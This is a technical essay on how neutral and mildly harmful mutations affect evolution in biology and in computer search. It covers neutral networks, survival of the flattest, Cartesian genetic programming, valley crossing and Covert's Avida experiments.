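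His best-known result is about how fast neutral substitutions happen. In a population of N members, each with a probability μ of a new neutral mutation, about Nμ such mutations appear per generation. Each one starts as a single copy among N and has no advantage, so its chance of eventually taking over is 1/N. The rate of neutral substitution is therefore

Nμ × 1/N = μ

The rate at which neutral changes accumulate does not depend on population size, so a larger population in a computer search would not accumulate them any faster per generation, although it would test more variants.

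Geneticists now assume neutrality by default. According to Nautilus' *How Neutral Theory Altered Ideas About Biodiversity*, anyone who wants to show that selection favours a DNA variant must first show that neutral change can't explain it.

Jianzhi Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan challenged the neutral theory in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (2025). They used data from experiments in which biologists made many mutants of a gene in yeast or the bacterium *E. coli* and compared their growth with the normal organism's. More than 1% of the mutations were beneficial (*A new theory of molecular evolution*, the university's 2025 announcement), which is far more than the theory allows.

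Beneficial mutations are much more likely to spread than neutral ones. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% has about a 0.2% chance of taking over a large population. In an effective population of ten million, a neutral mutation's chance is one in ten million, 20,000 times smaller. So even if beneficial mutations were only 1% as common as neutral ones, more than 99% of substitutions would be beneficial, and genes would evolve much faster than they do in nature.

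Zhang proposes that environments change before most beneficial mutations can take over, and that a mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in the next, a trade-off called antagonistic pleiotropy. To test the idea, the team evolved some yeast populations in a constant environment for 800 generations and moved others to a new growth medium every 80 generations. Far fewer beneficial mutations spread in the changing environment. Zhang describes the outcome as neutral even though the process was not.

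In the published referee reports, *Peer Review File* (2025), one referee worried that the main data set left out essential genes, in which mutations are more often lethal. The team replied that fewer than 20% of the genes in either species are essential, too few to alter the conclusion. The same referee pointed out that the yeast experiment shows beneficial mutations failing to spread but doesn't show them becoming neutral or harmful, and the team changed its wording. Another referee, Olivier Tenaillon, noted that the result depends on how fast the environment changes. If it changes slowly, beneficial mutations take over, and if it changes very fast, they hardly become more common. The growth data also come only from single-celled organisms.

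This dispute probably matters less for computer search than for biology. Most searches have a fixed scoring rule, so a beneficial variant has time to spread. And neutral mutations can lead to improvements whether or not most past substitutions were neutral.

### A small neutral network

Suppose six of the sixteen four-bit strings produce phenotype A, which scores 5. One other string, 1101, produces phenotype E, which scores 9. The remaining strings produce phenotypes B, C, D and F, which all score 0. This is the neutral network for A, with lines between strings that differ by one bit:

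```
0000 --- 0001
  |        |
0010 --- 0011 --- 0111 --- 1111
```

| String | Neutral neighbours | New phenotypes one mutation away |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 2 | B |
| 0001 | 2 | B, C |
| 0010 | 2 | B, C |
| 0011 | 3 | D |
| 0111 | 2 | C |
| 1111 | 1 | D, E, F |

All six strings score the same, but they differ in which phenotypes they can mutate into. A single mutation of 0000 can produce only one new phenotype, B, while single mutations from the network as a whole can produce all five. E can be reached only from 1111. A search that starts at 0000 and accepts only improvements never leaves it. If the search also accepts equal scores, it wanders along the network and finds E after an average of 68 mutations.

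Picking strings at random would find E in only 16 tries on average, because there are 16 strings. Neutral drift has no direction, but it stays among candidates that work. This gives it an advantage over guessing when working candidates are rare and better ones tend to be close to them.

Much of the evidence about neutral networks in nature comes from RNA, a chain molecule that folds into a shape. Many sequences fold into the same shape. *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms* describes computer experiments in which Huynen and colleagues changed RNA sequences step by step without changing their shape. The number of new shapes they found among neighbouring sequences kept growing in proportion to the number of steps. Fontana and Schuster simulated RNA populations evolving towards a target shape and saw long periods without progress, followed by sudden improvement.

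### Why populations gather at robust genotypes

In the long run, a single candidate drifting across a neutral network spends equal time at every genotype. A large population spreads out less evenly, as van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen showed in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999). They assumed that genotypes off the network have much lower fitness and leave few offspring.

If a genotype has L positions with A possible symbols at each, it has L(A − 1) neighbours. Suppose d of these are neutral and each copy has a probability μ of a single mutation. The chance that a copy stays on the network is then

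1 − μ · (1 − d / (L(A − 1)))

Members with more neutral neighbours therefore leave more descendants on the network, even though they are no fitter. Their descendants also tend to land near other well-connected genotypes. Over time, the population gathers where mutations do the least damage. Biologists call this resistance to mutation "robustness".

In a very large population, each genotype's share settles at a level proportional to the sum of its neighbours' shares. These shares form the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. The population's average neutral degree equals the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Neither the shares nor this average depends on the mutation rate or on the exact fitness of genotypes off the network.

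In the six-string network, an even spread would put 17% of the population at each string. The formula gives 24% at 0011, which has the most neutral neighbours, and 6% at 1111. The average neutral degree is 2.0 for the network and about 2.18 for the population. Here the population gathers away from the only portal, so robustness makes the improvement harder to find.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules 18 bases long. They listed all 51,028 sequences in one neutral network and found that, on average, 12.0 of a sequence's 54 neighbours were neutral. The theory predicted that a large population would average 15.7, and their simulated populations converged on that value whether they started from robust or fragile sequences.

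The effect disappears in small populations. If the population size times the mutation rate is far below 1, nearly all members have the same genotype, and the population drifts like a single candidate. In the RNA simulations, the effect reached full strength when this product was about 500. By that measure, a program search with a few dozen candidates would show only part of the effect, even if it mutated every copy.

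### Survival of the flattest

When mutations are frequent, robustness to them can matter more than fitness. A population on a tall, narrow fitness peak keeps producing mutants with much lower fitness, while one on a lower but broader peak produces fewer. The population on the broader peak can therefore win in the long run, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for peaks shaped like a bell curve. Let f_max be the height of the peak, s its width, σ the typical size of a mutation and d the number of dimensions in which genotypes can vary. With ν = σ²/s², the population's long-run growth factor per generation is

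λ = f_max · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

As ν approaches zero, the fraction approaches 1 and the growth factor approaches the height of the peak. Larger mutations or a narrower peak reduce the growth factor.

For example, take one peak with height 10 and width 1, and another with height 6 and width 5. Suppose they are far enough apart that mutations don't lead from one to the other. The formula gives these growth factors:

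| Mutation size | Dimensions | Tall, narrow peak | Low, broad peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.10 | 5.43 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.82 | 4.91 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.84 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.08 | 2.21 |

With two dimensions, the tall peak wins when mutations are small, but the broad one wins when they are twice as large. With ten dimensions, the broad peak wins in both cases, because a mutation that changes ten things at once has more ways to move off a narrow peak.

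Harris cites experiments with viruses that confirmed the effect. It is less clear how far the effect carries over to AI. The formula assumes that a mutation and its reverse are equally likely, which Harris thinks is wrong for AI systems that design their own successors. Elitist selection also changes the result. It keeps an unmutated copy of the best candidate, so the search can't lose the tall peak once it has found it, although it may still waste many tests on that candidate's bad offspring.

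### How robustness can help evolution

Robustness seems to be bad for evolvability, the capacity to produce useful new variants. If most mutations have no effect, few of them can be improvements. In the six-string network, the most robust string, 0011, can produce only one new phenotype.

The usual explanation, which *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms* attributes to Andreas Wagner, is that a neutral mutation brings no benefit by itself but lets the population reach unexplored parts of the search space over many generations. A single robust genotype can reach few new phenotypes, while a population spread over a large neutral network can reach many. Robustness can therefore increase variety later, even though it reduces variety in the next generation.

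A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose each candidate has 100 neighbours, and a search makes 1,000 random mutations, accepting the neutral ones and rejecting the rest. Assume also that each neutral step leads to an entirely new set of neighbours. The number of different non-neutral variants that the search sees depends on how many neighbours are neutral:

| Neutral neighbours out of 100 | Different non-neutral variants seen |
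|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | about 520 |
| 10 | about 820 |
| 50 | about 490 |
| 90 | about 100 |

When a variant has no neutral neighbours, the search keeps testing the same 100 variants. If 90 of those 100 neighbours are neutral, the search moves constantly, but nine in ten mutations produce nothing new. A small amount of neutrality brings most of the benefit.

The assumption about new neighbours is optimistic, because in real encodings neighbouring genotypes usually give access to many of the same phenotypes. A search may therefore need to drift a long way before it finds anything different. Even so, the survey reports a similar result from Fonseca and Correia, who designed two redundant encodings in which a few extra bits were enough to put more new phenotypes within reach of each phenotype.

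### Cartesian genetic programming

The best-known argument about neutrality in evolutionary computation concerns Cartesian genetic programming, a method that Julian Miller and colleagues developed for evolving programs and circuits. The genotype is a list of whole numbers describing a set of nodes. Some of the numbers specify each node's function and the sources of its inputs, and the rest specify which nodes supply the output.

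Usually, some nodes have no connection to the output. Suppose node 1 computes "x AND y" and supplies the output, while node 2 computes "x OR y" and is unused. A mutation that changes node 2 to "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true, is neutral because it doesn't affect the output. If a later mutation connects the output to node 2, the program switches from computing AND to computing exclusive or. Unused nodes can therefore collect changes that would have been harmful in active ones.

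Neutral changes can help only if the search accepts offspring that score the same as their parents. In *Needles in Haystacks Are Not Hard to Find with Neutrality* (2002), Yu and Miller compared runs with and without neutrality on even-parity problems, in which a program must decide whether an even number of its inputs are 1. They tested versions with 5, 8, 10 and 12 inputs and got better results with neutrality. On the 12-input version, 55% of the runs succeeded.

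Three years later, Collins replied with *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Harder with Neutrality*. According to *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms*, which describes both papers, Collins objected to the choice of problem. Yu and Miller had built programs from functions that test whether two inputs are equal or different. Any such program that ignores even one of the 12 inputs gets exactly half the cases right, so its score doesn't show whether it is close to a solution. Collins found that random search did better than the reported 55%.

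Collins' reply weakens this evidence considerably. Accepting ties may well have been better than rejecting them, but a search that rejects them can hardly move on such a flat landscape, so beating it doesn't prove much. The result also doesn't show that drift is an efficient way to search.

Other experiments used problems with more informative scores. Vassilev and Miller evolved circuits that multiply two three-bit numbers and argued that neutrality helped the search avoid local optima. They also found fewer neutral mutations close to the best solution. Miller and Smith got their best results on a parity problem and a smaller multiplier when the genotype had a lot of unused material, but could not fully explain why. These results are harder to dismiss than the one on 12-input parity, because a multiplier can be partly correct. But changing the amount of unused material also changes other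 things about the search, so the effect of drift is hard to isolate.

### Adding neutrality on purpose

Cartesian genetic programming has neutrality built into its encoding, but researchers have also added neutrality to ordinary problems to study its effects. The clearest of these experiments is in *An empirical investigation of how and why neutrality affects evolutionary search* (Galván-López and Poli, 2006), which adds a ninth bit, the neutrality bit, to strings of eight bits. When this bit is 0, the other eight determine the score as usual, and when it is 1, the string gets a fixed score regardless of the other bits. This doubles the number of strings from 256 to 512 but adds no new solutions.

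The first test was OneMax, in which a string's score is its number of 1s, up to a maximum of 8. OneMax has no local optima for neutrality to help the search escape. With a population of 20, the search needed 9.6 generations on average without neutrality, 17 when neutral strings scored 5, and 111.3 when they scored 7. At 7, a neutral string beats every ordinary string with fewer than seven 1s, so most candidates become neutral and wander at random.

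Their other problem was deceptive, meaning that the scores mostly lead away from the best solution. The best string, 11111111, scores 40, but 00000000 scores 39 and is a local optimum with a much larger basin of attraction (the set of strings from which rising scores lead to it). Galván-López and Poli ran each version 100 times for 300 generations and counted how many runs found the best string.

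| Start | Population | No neutrality | Neutral strings score 38 | Neutral strings score 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 61% | 42% | 51% |
| Random | 100 | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Wrong basin | 20 | 7% | 26% | 2% |
| Wrong basin | 60 | 17% | 68% | 12% |
| Wrong basin | 100 | 31% | 86% | 23% |

With a random start, neutrality mostly reduced success, though in the largest population it made no real difference when neutral strings scored 38. When all candidates started in the wrong basin, neutrality made success roughly three to five times as likely, depending on the population size, but only if neutral strings scored 38. A candidate could then turn on its neutrality bit, drift into the other basin and turn the bit off near the best string. Only the two optima score above 38, so drifting candidates survived long enough to get there. When neutral strings scored 23, the lowest score on the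 problem, they rarely left enough descendants to cross.

The strings are very short, and a random population of 100 already covers a large part of the search space, so the exact percentages don't carry over to larger problems. But later theoretical work on long strings, summarized in the survey, also found that neutrality helps on some problems and hurts on others. Doerr and colleagues analysed a simple algorithm with one parent and one child and added the same kind of neutrality to three problems. The neutrality made OneMax and one deceptive problem exponentially slower to solve. On another deceptive problem, which has two local optima, it reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial.

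More elaborate encodings have also produced conflicting results. Shackleton and colleagues tried several redundant mappings from genotype to phenotype. One, which they found helpful, was a random Boolean network, a set of simple switches that set one another's states and so determine the phenotype. Knowles and Watson then tested this mapping on three problems and found that both a genetic algorithm and a simple hill-climber did better without it. They suggested that it made the search more like random guessing.

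Robot experiments also gave conflicting results. Shipman evolved controllers for a robot that had to travel along a corridor. A highly neutral encoding helped the search find many more phenotypes and eventually better ones, but the search did not find the best solutions in fewer generations. Smith and colleagues evolved a robot controller for a shape-recognition task and concluded that the population did nothing useful during its neutral periods.

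### What decides whether neutrality helps

Whether the search would have been stuck without neutrality explains most of these results. Without it, the search usually got stuck on a deceptive problem with a bad starting point, but it wouldn't have on OneMax, where drift only slowed it down. Beaudoin and colleagues built landscapes with adjustable neutrality and found that increasing the neutrality made hard problems easier and easy problems harder, according to *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms*. Lobo and colleagues report that neutrality helps on rugged landscapes, which have many local optima, and hurts on smooth ones.

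To help later search, drift also has to make new improvements easier to reach. Renaming a variable in a program is a neutral change that usually doesn't do this. Splitting a long function into two may also leave the score unchanged, but a later improvement may then need one edit instead of several. Counting neutral mutations would treat the two changes alike, even though only the second is likely to help later search.

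Accepting ties in an existing encoding doesn't enlarge the search space, but adding redundant genotypes does. Galván-López and Poli argue that the benefit of adding them may be too small to make up for the resulting lower density of solutions. Accepting existing ties can also be a mistake, as Jansen and Wegener's functions show, but the case for it is much stronger than the case for adding neutrality to every problem.

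Some neutral variants don't need to be evaluated. In Cartesian genetic programming, the search program can check whether a mutation changed only unused nodes. Downing used a different representation of Boolean functions, with special mutations that can't change what the function computes, and copied the parent's score to the child after these mutations. Downing solved every parity problem from 7 to 17 inputs, but the representation also made it easy to reuse parts of a solution, so the success wasn't due to neutrality alone.

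A search that accepts ties still has to choose which member of the plateau to breed from. Many methods always continue from the latest one, even if an earlier one looked more promising. Marmion and colleagues designed a search called VEGAS that keeps every plateau member it has scored. It favours members whose neighbours have scored well so far and adds a bonus for members it has rarely tried. In tests on artificial 64-bit landscapes, they found that keeping the whole plateau and guiding the choice among its members were both important. VEGAS never moves to a lower-scoring candidate, but low-scoring neighbours still affect which member it chooses next.

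## Mildly harmful variants: evidence that they can be stepping stones

When every variant one change away is worse than the current one, accepting equally good variants doesn't help. A search that makes one change at a time must then accept a loss or stay where it is. Biologists have argued since the 1930s about how often evolution makes progress through such losses. More recently, they have tested the idea by switching off harmful mutations in populations of self-copying programs.

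The case for keeping mildly harmful variants has four premises:

1. Some improvements need two or more changes.
2. At least one of those changes lowers fitness when it happens alone.
3. The lineage of a harmful variant sometimes lasts long enough to gain the next change.
4. In the long run, the resulting improvements are worth more than the cost of carrying all the harmful variants that lead nowhere.

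The first three claims only have to hold occasionally, but the fourth is harder to establish because it is about the overall balance. Critics also object that a population could usually have reached the same improvement without any losses.

### Sign epistasis

Epistasis means that the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the genotype. In sign epistasis, a mutation that is harmful in one genotype is beneficial in another. This table gives made-up fitness values for two mutations, A and B:

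| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| **With A** | 0.99 | 1.10 |

Mutation A lowers fitness by 1% alone but raises it by about 12% in a genotype that already has mutation B. B is also harmful alone and beneficial with A, so a population that gains one mutation at a time has to go through a less fit genotype whichever comes first. If B were neutral alone, the population could avoid the loss by gaining B first, even though A would still show sign epistasis (harmful without B, beneficial with it).

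Programmers run into the same problem when they change a file format. If they change only the code that writes the files, or only the code that reads them, the program fails some of its tests, but changing both may make it faster.

Biologists have seen sign epistasis repeatedly in experiments, according to Ochs and Desai (2015). *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) describes an example from *E. coli*. Mutations that make it resistant to an antibiotic usually slow its growth when no antibiotic is present. Schrag and colleagues found that resistant bacteria gained further mutations that reversed almost all of this slowdown. When the researchers removed the resistance, those further mutations were harmful by themselves.

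### How a population crosses a fitness valley

A harmful mutation can spread to the whole population by chance, after which some member gains the second mutation. This is called sequential fixation, and it happens mostly in small populations, where drift is strong. In a large population, the harmful mutation almost always stays rare and dies out, but one of its few carriers may gain the second mutation before that happens. The double mutant's descendants then take over, so the population moves from one fitness peak to the other without the harmful mutation ever becoming common on its own. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling.

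Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, work out how often tunnelling happens. Write N for the population size, μ₀ and μ₁ for the rates of the first and second mutations, s for the advantage of the double mutant, and δ for the cost of the first mutation alone. If the first mutation is neutral, the number of successful crossings per generation is about

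N · μ₀ · √(μ₁ · s)

and if it is harmful, the number is about

N · μ₀ · μ₁ · s / δ

The formula for harmful mutations applies when the fitness disadvantage δ is well above 2√(μ₁s). If δ is much smaller than that, selection hardly affects the lineage before the second mutation arrives, and the neutral formula is close enough.

For example, in a population of 10,000 with mutation rates of 0.00001, the first mutation appears about once every ten generations. In this example, that mutation lowers fitness by 0.01, and the final variant has a fitness advantage of 0.1.

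If the first mutation is neutral, most of the new lineages die out within a few generations, but about one in 1,000 grows to around 1,000 members and lasts for around 1,000 generations. The second mutation then has roughly a million chances to occur, and it occurs about ten times. Even beneficial mutants usually die out by chance while rare, and one with an advantage of 0.1 has about a 10% chance of surviving, so about one of the ten survives. About one in 1,000 first mutations therefore leads to a crossing, and the average wait is about 10,000 generations.

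If the first mutation reduces fitness by 1% (δ = 0.01), selection keeps its lineage from growing much beyond 1/δ, or 100 members. About one lineage in 100 gets that far, and it lasts for around 100 generations, so the second mutation has about 10,000 chances to occur. It does so in about one in ten of these lineages and then survives one time in ten. Only one in 10,000 first mutations leads to a crossing, and the wait is about 100,000 generations, ten times longer than by the neutral route.

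The same theory gives these waits for other costs:

| Cost of the first mutation | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|
| None | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 16,000 |
| 1% | about 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1,000,000 |

Both mutations would take about 10 million generations to appear in the same birth. Getting them one at a time is ten times faster, even when the first lowers fitness by 10%.

The number of harmful steps before the improvement matters more than the size of each loss. If the example needed two harmful steps, each reducing fitness by 1%, the wait would be 1,000 times longer, while a second neutral step would make the neutral crossing take only about ten times longer. Tunnelling is therefore plausible through one or two small losses, but not through a long series of them.

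Weissman and colleagues find that a large population will sometimes cross a fitness valley even when it could have gained a beneficial mutation directly, because all the routes are open at once and the population takes whichever succeeds first.

### Wright's shifting balance theory

In his 1932 paper on fitness landscapes, Sewall Wright also proposed that small populations cross valleys by drift. His shifting balance theory, which Covert summarizes, assumes that a species consists of many small groups with a little migration between them. It has three phases:

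1. In one group, drift is strong enough to spread harmful mutations, which takes the group into a valley.
2. The group reaches the foot of a higher peak, and selection takes it up.
3. Migrants spread the fitter genotype to the other groups.

The formulas of Weissman and colleagues imply that dividing a population into small isolated groups can make it cross a valley much sooner. If the population of 10,000 from the example is split into 100 isolated groups of 100, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has about a 0.6% chance of spreading through its whole group. That is nearly 60 times its chance of leading to a crossing by tunnelling in the undivided population. Some group will then cross the valley after roughly 6,000 generations, compared with 100,000 for the undivided population. But if the mutation lowers fitness by 10%, selection against it is too strong even in groups of 100, and dividing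 the population no longer helps.

Wright's theory therefore needs groups small enough for drift to overcome selection but large enough for selection to move them up the next peak, as well as the right amount of migration. In 1997 Coyne and colleagues questioned these conditions and argued that ordinary selection in a large population, as in the theory of Wright's rival R. A. Fisher, explains adaptation without them.

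Designers of genetic algorithms borrowed Wright's idea anyway, dividing populations into islands as FunSearch and OpenEvolve do. Several studies that Covert cites found that a divided population is less likely to get stuck early than a single population of the same total size. This is only weak evidence for valley crossing, since the benefit could also come from islands limiting the spread of early successes.

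### Avida

To find out how much harmful mutations contribute, a researcher would have to prevent them and see what happens. Nobody can do this with living organisms, but researchers can do it in Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space on a grid. A new program usually overwrites one of its parent's neighbours, so the programs that copy themselves fastest take over.

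A program can speed up by copying itself more efficiently or by performing any of nine logic operations on binary numbers, which give it extra processor time. The simplest operations double its speed. The hardest, EQU, checks whether two numbers match bit by bit and multiplies its speed by 32. Every run starts from a program that can only copy itself.

Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida in 2003 to study how complex functions evolve. According to Covert, EQU evolved in 23 of their populations, and in five of these a harmful mutation came immediately before the one that produced EQU. The researchers undid the harmful mutation in the first program in each of the five lineages that performed EQU. Three of the five programs could then no longer perform it, so those three needed the harmful mutation to perform EQU. The test covered only the last step before EQU, and it could not show whether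 those populations would have evolved EQU some other way.

### Switching off harmful mutations

Covert's experiments, later published as *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski, Wilke and Ofria, 2013), went much further. Each treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, which evolved for about 45,000 generations. Every program had 50 instructions, and each birth had a 25% chance of changing one of them. A birth never changed two instructions at once, so no population could jump over a fitness valley with a double mutation.

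Before a mutant entered the population, Avida ran it separately and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was of a forbidden kind, Avida dealt with it in one of two ways:

- **Reversion** undid the mutation, so the offspring was an exact copy of its parent. This reduces the total number of mutations, which could slow evolution by itself.
- **Replacement** undid the mutation and tried new ones until it found one that was allowed, up to 100 times. This keeps up the number of mutations but makes the other kinds more common, including lethal ones.

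Covert used both methods because they have different side effects, and added versions to address the remaining problems. One version replaced lethal mutations as well as harmful ones, leaving only neutral and beneficial mutations. Others allowed harmful mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1%, in case these nearly neutral mutations were responsible for the results. In every treatment, Covert also sterilized programs that copied themselves inaccurately, because they could have introduced extra mutations. Covert measured success by the fitness of the most common program at the end.

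| Mutations disabled | Versions | Final fitness compared with normal populations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | Significantly lower in all five |
| Neutral | 5 | Lower in all five, significantly so in three |
| Harmful and neutral | 5 | Far lower in all five |
| Lethal | 2 | No significant difference |

Populations without harmful mutations did worse than normal populations, even when Avida replaced those mutations with neutral and beneficial ones. They also did worse when mutations that reduced fitness by up to 1% were allowed, so at least part of the benefit came from mutations that reduced it more. The normal populations ended up fitter despite the full fitness losses from their harmful mutations, which is direct evidence for the fourth premise under these conditions.

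In the two versions of the experiment where neutral mutations had no significant effect, only exact ties counted as neutral, so mutations with tiny effects were still allowed. Populations without neutral mutations also seem to have relied more on harmful ones. In one such treatment, 424 harmful mutations in the ancestry of the final programs later became beneficial, compared with 106 in the normal populations. When Covert disabled both kinds, the populations hardly adapted. Either kind can apparently make up for part of the loss of the other, but beneficial mutations can't make up for the loss of both.

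### Stepping stones or luck?

These results don't show which harmful mutations helped. A harmful mutation can spread because it is in the same program as a very beneficial one (biologists call this hitchhiking), so a successful lineage may contain a harmful mutation that it would have done better without.

Covert therefore traced the ancestry of the most common final program in each of the 50 normal populations. The lineages contained 22,263 mutations, of which 1,746 were harmful when they arose and 626 reduced fitness by more than 1%. For each of the 626, Covert copied the later programs in the lineage with only that mutation undone. The mutation was still harmful if undoing it made the program fitter, and had become beneficial if undoing it made the program less fit. In 106 cases, the mutation became beneficial and the program ended up fitter than the parent that preceded the mutation.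 Thirty-six of these mutations were still present in the final programs.

One of the 36 harmful mutations undid an earlier improvement in copying speed, reducing the program's fitness by 9%. A neutral mutation followed, and then a third mutation enabled the program to perform EQU and made it eight times as fit as it had been before the harmful one. Without the harmful mutation, the third would have reduced fitness by 99%.

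To test whether the harmful mutation was necessary, Covert started 20 new populations from the harmful mutant and 20 from its parent, with further harmful mutations disabled in all 40. After about 3,600 generations, EQU had evolved in all 20 populations that started from the mutant and in none of the others. Covert then started 20 more from the parent with harmful mutations allowed. EQU evolved in 13 of them, so the original result was not a rare accident. All 13 went through a harmful mutation, nine by the original route and four by different ones.

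Covert repeated the paired test for all 36 mutations. The harmful mutant did significantly better than its parent in 11 cases, and the parent never did significantly better. In six of the 11, the mutant's populations ended up at least ten times as fit because they evolved new logic operations. In the other five, the gain was smaller and came from faster copying. The remaining 25 mutations made no significant difference. All of them had become beneficial in their lineages, so without the replays a researcher could easily have counted them as stepping stones too.

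Covert also replayed, with neutral mutations allowed, 247 mutations from populations that had evolved without them. Only 23 of the harmful mutants did significantly better than their parents, and eight did significantly worse. Many of the harmful mutations had probably been useful in the original populations only because no neutral mutations were available instead.

Eleven stepping stones in 50 populations is not many. In a blog post about the work, Covert compares evolution to playing blackjack for so long that the right two mutations can come up, even though they are unlikely in any one hand.

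### Evolving RNA molecules

Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, studied a system closer to biology than Avida's artificial programs. They simulated populations of 1,000 RNA molecules, each 76 bases long. A molecule's fitness depended on how closely its predicted folded shape matched a target and how stable the shape was. The harm or benefit of each mutation therefore came from a model of folding rather than from values the researchers assigned.

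They ran 100 populations for 5,000 generations at each of three mutation rates, and fewer populations for less time at a fourth. They then looked at the initially harmful mutations that had spread to at least 95% of a population. As Covert did later, they undid each mutation in descendants that carried it to see whether it was still harmful. More than half had become beneficial before they finished spreading. The rest had spread by drift or hitchhiking.

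Populations with higher mutation rates accumulated more harmful mutations but also reached higher average fitness, up to a rate of 0.32 mutations per molecule per generation. At a rate of 0.95, fitness collapsed. Higher mutation rates also produce more beneficial mutations, which may explain much of the improvement at rates up to 0.32.

Cowperthwaite and colleagues did not run populations without harmful mutations, so they could not tell how much the reversals contributed to the final result. Successful mutations of any kind were also rare, at around one in 100,000. Their simulations do show that reversals happen in a second, quite different system and account for most of the harmful mutations that spread.

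### Could the populations have gone round?

The bypass objection is that a genotype has so many neighbours that some route without a loss of fitness usually exists. Covert describes a study by Weinreich and colleagues of five mutations that together make *E. coli* highly resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, 18 of which never involve a loss of fitness. A population could therefore evolve this resistance without crossing a fitness valley, although most orders were inaccessible to it.

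Covert's results partly support the objection. In every treatment without harmful mutations, at least one population reached the highest fitness seen in the normal populations, so harmful mutations weren't strictly necessary to reach it.

A harmful mutation in a successful lineage does not prove that the population needed it, and one of the 36 replayed mutations shows how a population can bypass such a step. The parent was two mutations away from EQU, and they could occur in either order. One order began with a loss of 4%, and the other began with a neutral change. Both sets of 20 replays evolved EQU every time, even with new harmful mutations disabled. When Covert allowed all mutations and ran 50 more populations from the parent, 49 evolved EQU. Of these, 21 took the neutral route, 19 took the harmful one, and the rest found other routes.

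However, a bypass is useful only if the population finds it in time. Most populations without harmful mutations ended up less fit after 45,000 generations, even though better genotypes were reachable. In the case with the 9% loss, none of the 20 populations that had to avoid the loss found a way around it in 3,600 generations. They might have found one eventually, but a search with a limited budget has to stop at some point. The stronger claim, that some peaks are impossible to leave without a loss, is very hard to prove because nobody can check every route.

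Erik van Nimwegen and James Crutchfield argued in 2000 that evolution should favor neutral routes, because their populations crossed neutral stretches much faster than valleys. Covert points out that every population in their experiments had to cross both, so none had a choice between them. The even split in Covert's replays shows that evolution doesn't always favor neutral routes. Avida's high mutation rate and large rewards probably helped the harmful route, since both make it more likely that a lineage will gain the second mutation and survive.

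The ban on double mutations may also make harmful variants look more useful than they would be in other searches. A language model that edits code can change the part that writes a file and the part that reads it in the same edit, without first producing a broken version. Harmful stepping stones are likely to matter most for improvements that need several changes the model would not make together.

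### How much depends on large rewards?

Avida's rewards are very large by biological standards. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) reran Avida with smaller rewards. With the default rewards, which multiply fitness by 2 to 32, nearly all nine logic operations evolved. When each operation raised fitness by about 20%, only half of them evolved, and at 7.5% or less, none did. Cutting rewards to that level also made existing operations disappear.

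Nelson and Sanford's results don't support their broader suggestion that living things lose functions in the same way. Their programs averaged 0.85 mutations per generation, more than three times as many as Covert's, so mutation destroyed the operations much faster. They themselves cite a mutation in *E. coli* that raised fitness by only 1.4% and still took over a laboratory population within 2,000 generations.

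The objection is still serious for valley crossing, because the rate in the tunnelling formula for harmful mutations is proportional to the final advantage. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, the wait in the earlier example would rise from 100,000 generations to about a million. Avida's large rewards must have made crossings more common than they would be in most natural populations. But five of Covert's 11 stepping stones led only to faster copying, so the effect did not depend entirely on the rewards for logic operations.

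The size of the rewards is less of a problem in computer search, because designers choose the scoring rule and scores can jump when a program finally works. But many searches instead progress through a long series of tiny gains.

### The cost of carrying harmful variants

Harmful mutations keep arising, so a population is always less fit on average than it would be without them. Geneticists call this loss the mutational load. Drift adds to the problem in small populations. If they reproduce asexually, chance can eliminate all the members with the fewest harmful mutations. The population can't easily regain members with so few, and the loss can repeat, a process known as Muller's ratchet.

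Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, measured how much harmful mutations reduced adaptation in simulated populations of 10,000. Their model had no epistasis, so a harmful mutation stayed harmful whatever mutations came later and could never be a stepping stone. When beneficial mutations were plentiful, harmful ones often hitchhiked with them and reduced the fitness gains.

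Moderately harmful mutations did the most damage. In one set of runs, beneficial mutations raised fitness by 2% on average, and harmful ones arose in about one in ten births. Adaptation was slowest when the harmful mutations lowered fitness by about 2% on average, and in that case fitness fell slightly over time. Selection quickly removes very harmful mutations, and those with tiny effects do little damage even if they spread. Moderately harmful ones last long enough to accumulate and lower fitness enough to matter.

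A standard formula shows how badly they can accumulate. If harmful mutations arise at a rate U per birth and each costs δ, the share of a large population that carries none is about

e^(−U/δ)

With U = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, only 0.7% of members carry no harmful mutations, so nearly every beneficial mutation arises in a member that already carries some.

The case for keeping harmful variants as stepping stones therefore depends on how harmful they are. Tiny losses add little load, and populations cross shallow valleys almost as fast as plateaus, so there is little reason to avoid them. For losses of one or two percent, crossings are much slower and the load can be at its highest, so the improvements on the other side have to be large to justify keeping these variants.

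The decline also tends to stop. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, kept populations of a virus so small that drift overwhelmed selection. Fitness fell and then levelled off, mainly because beneficial mutations became much more common as fitness declined, since a less fit virus has more that a mutation can improve.

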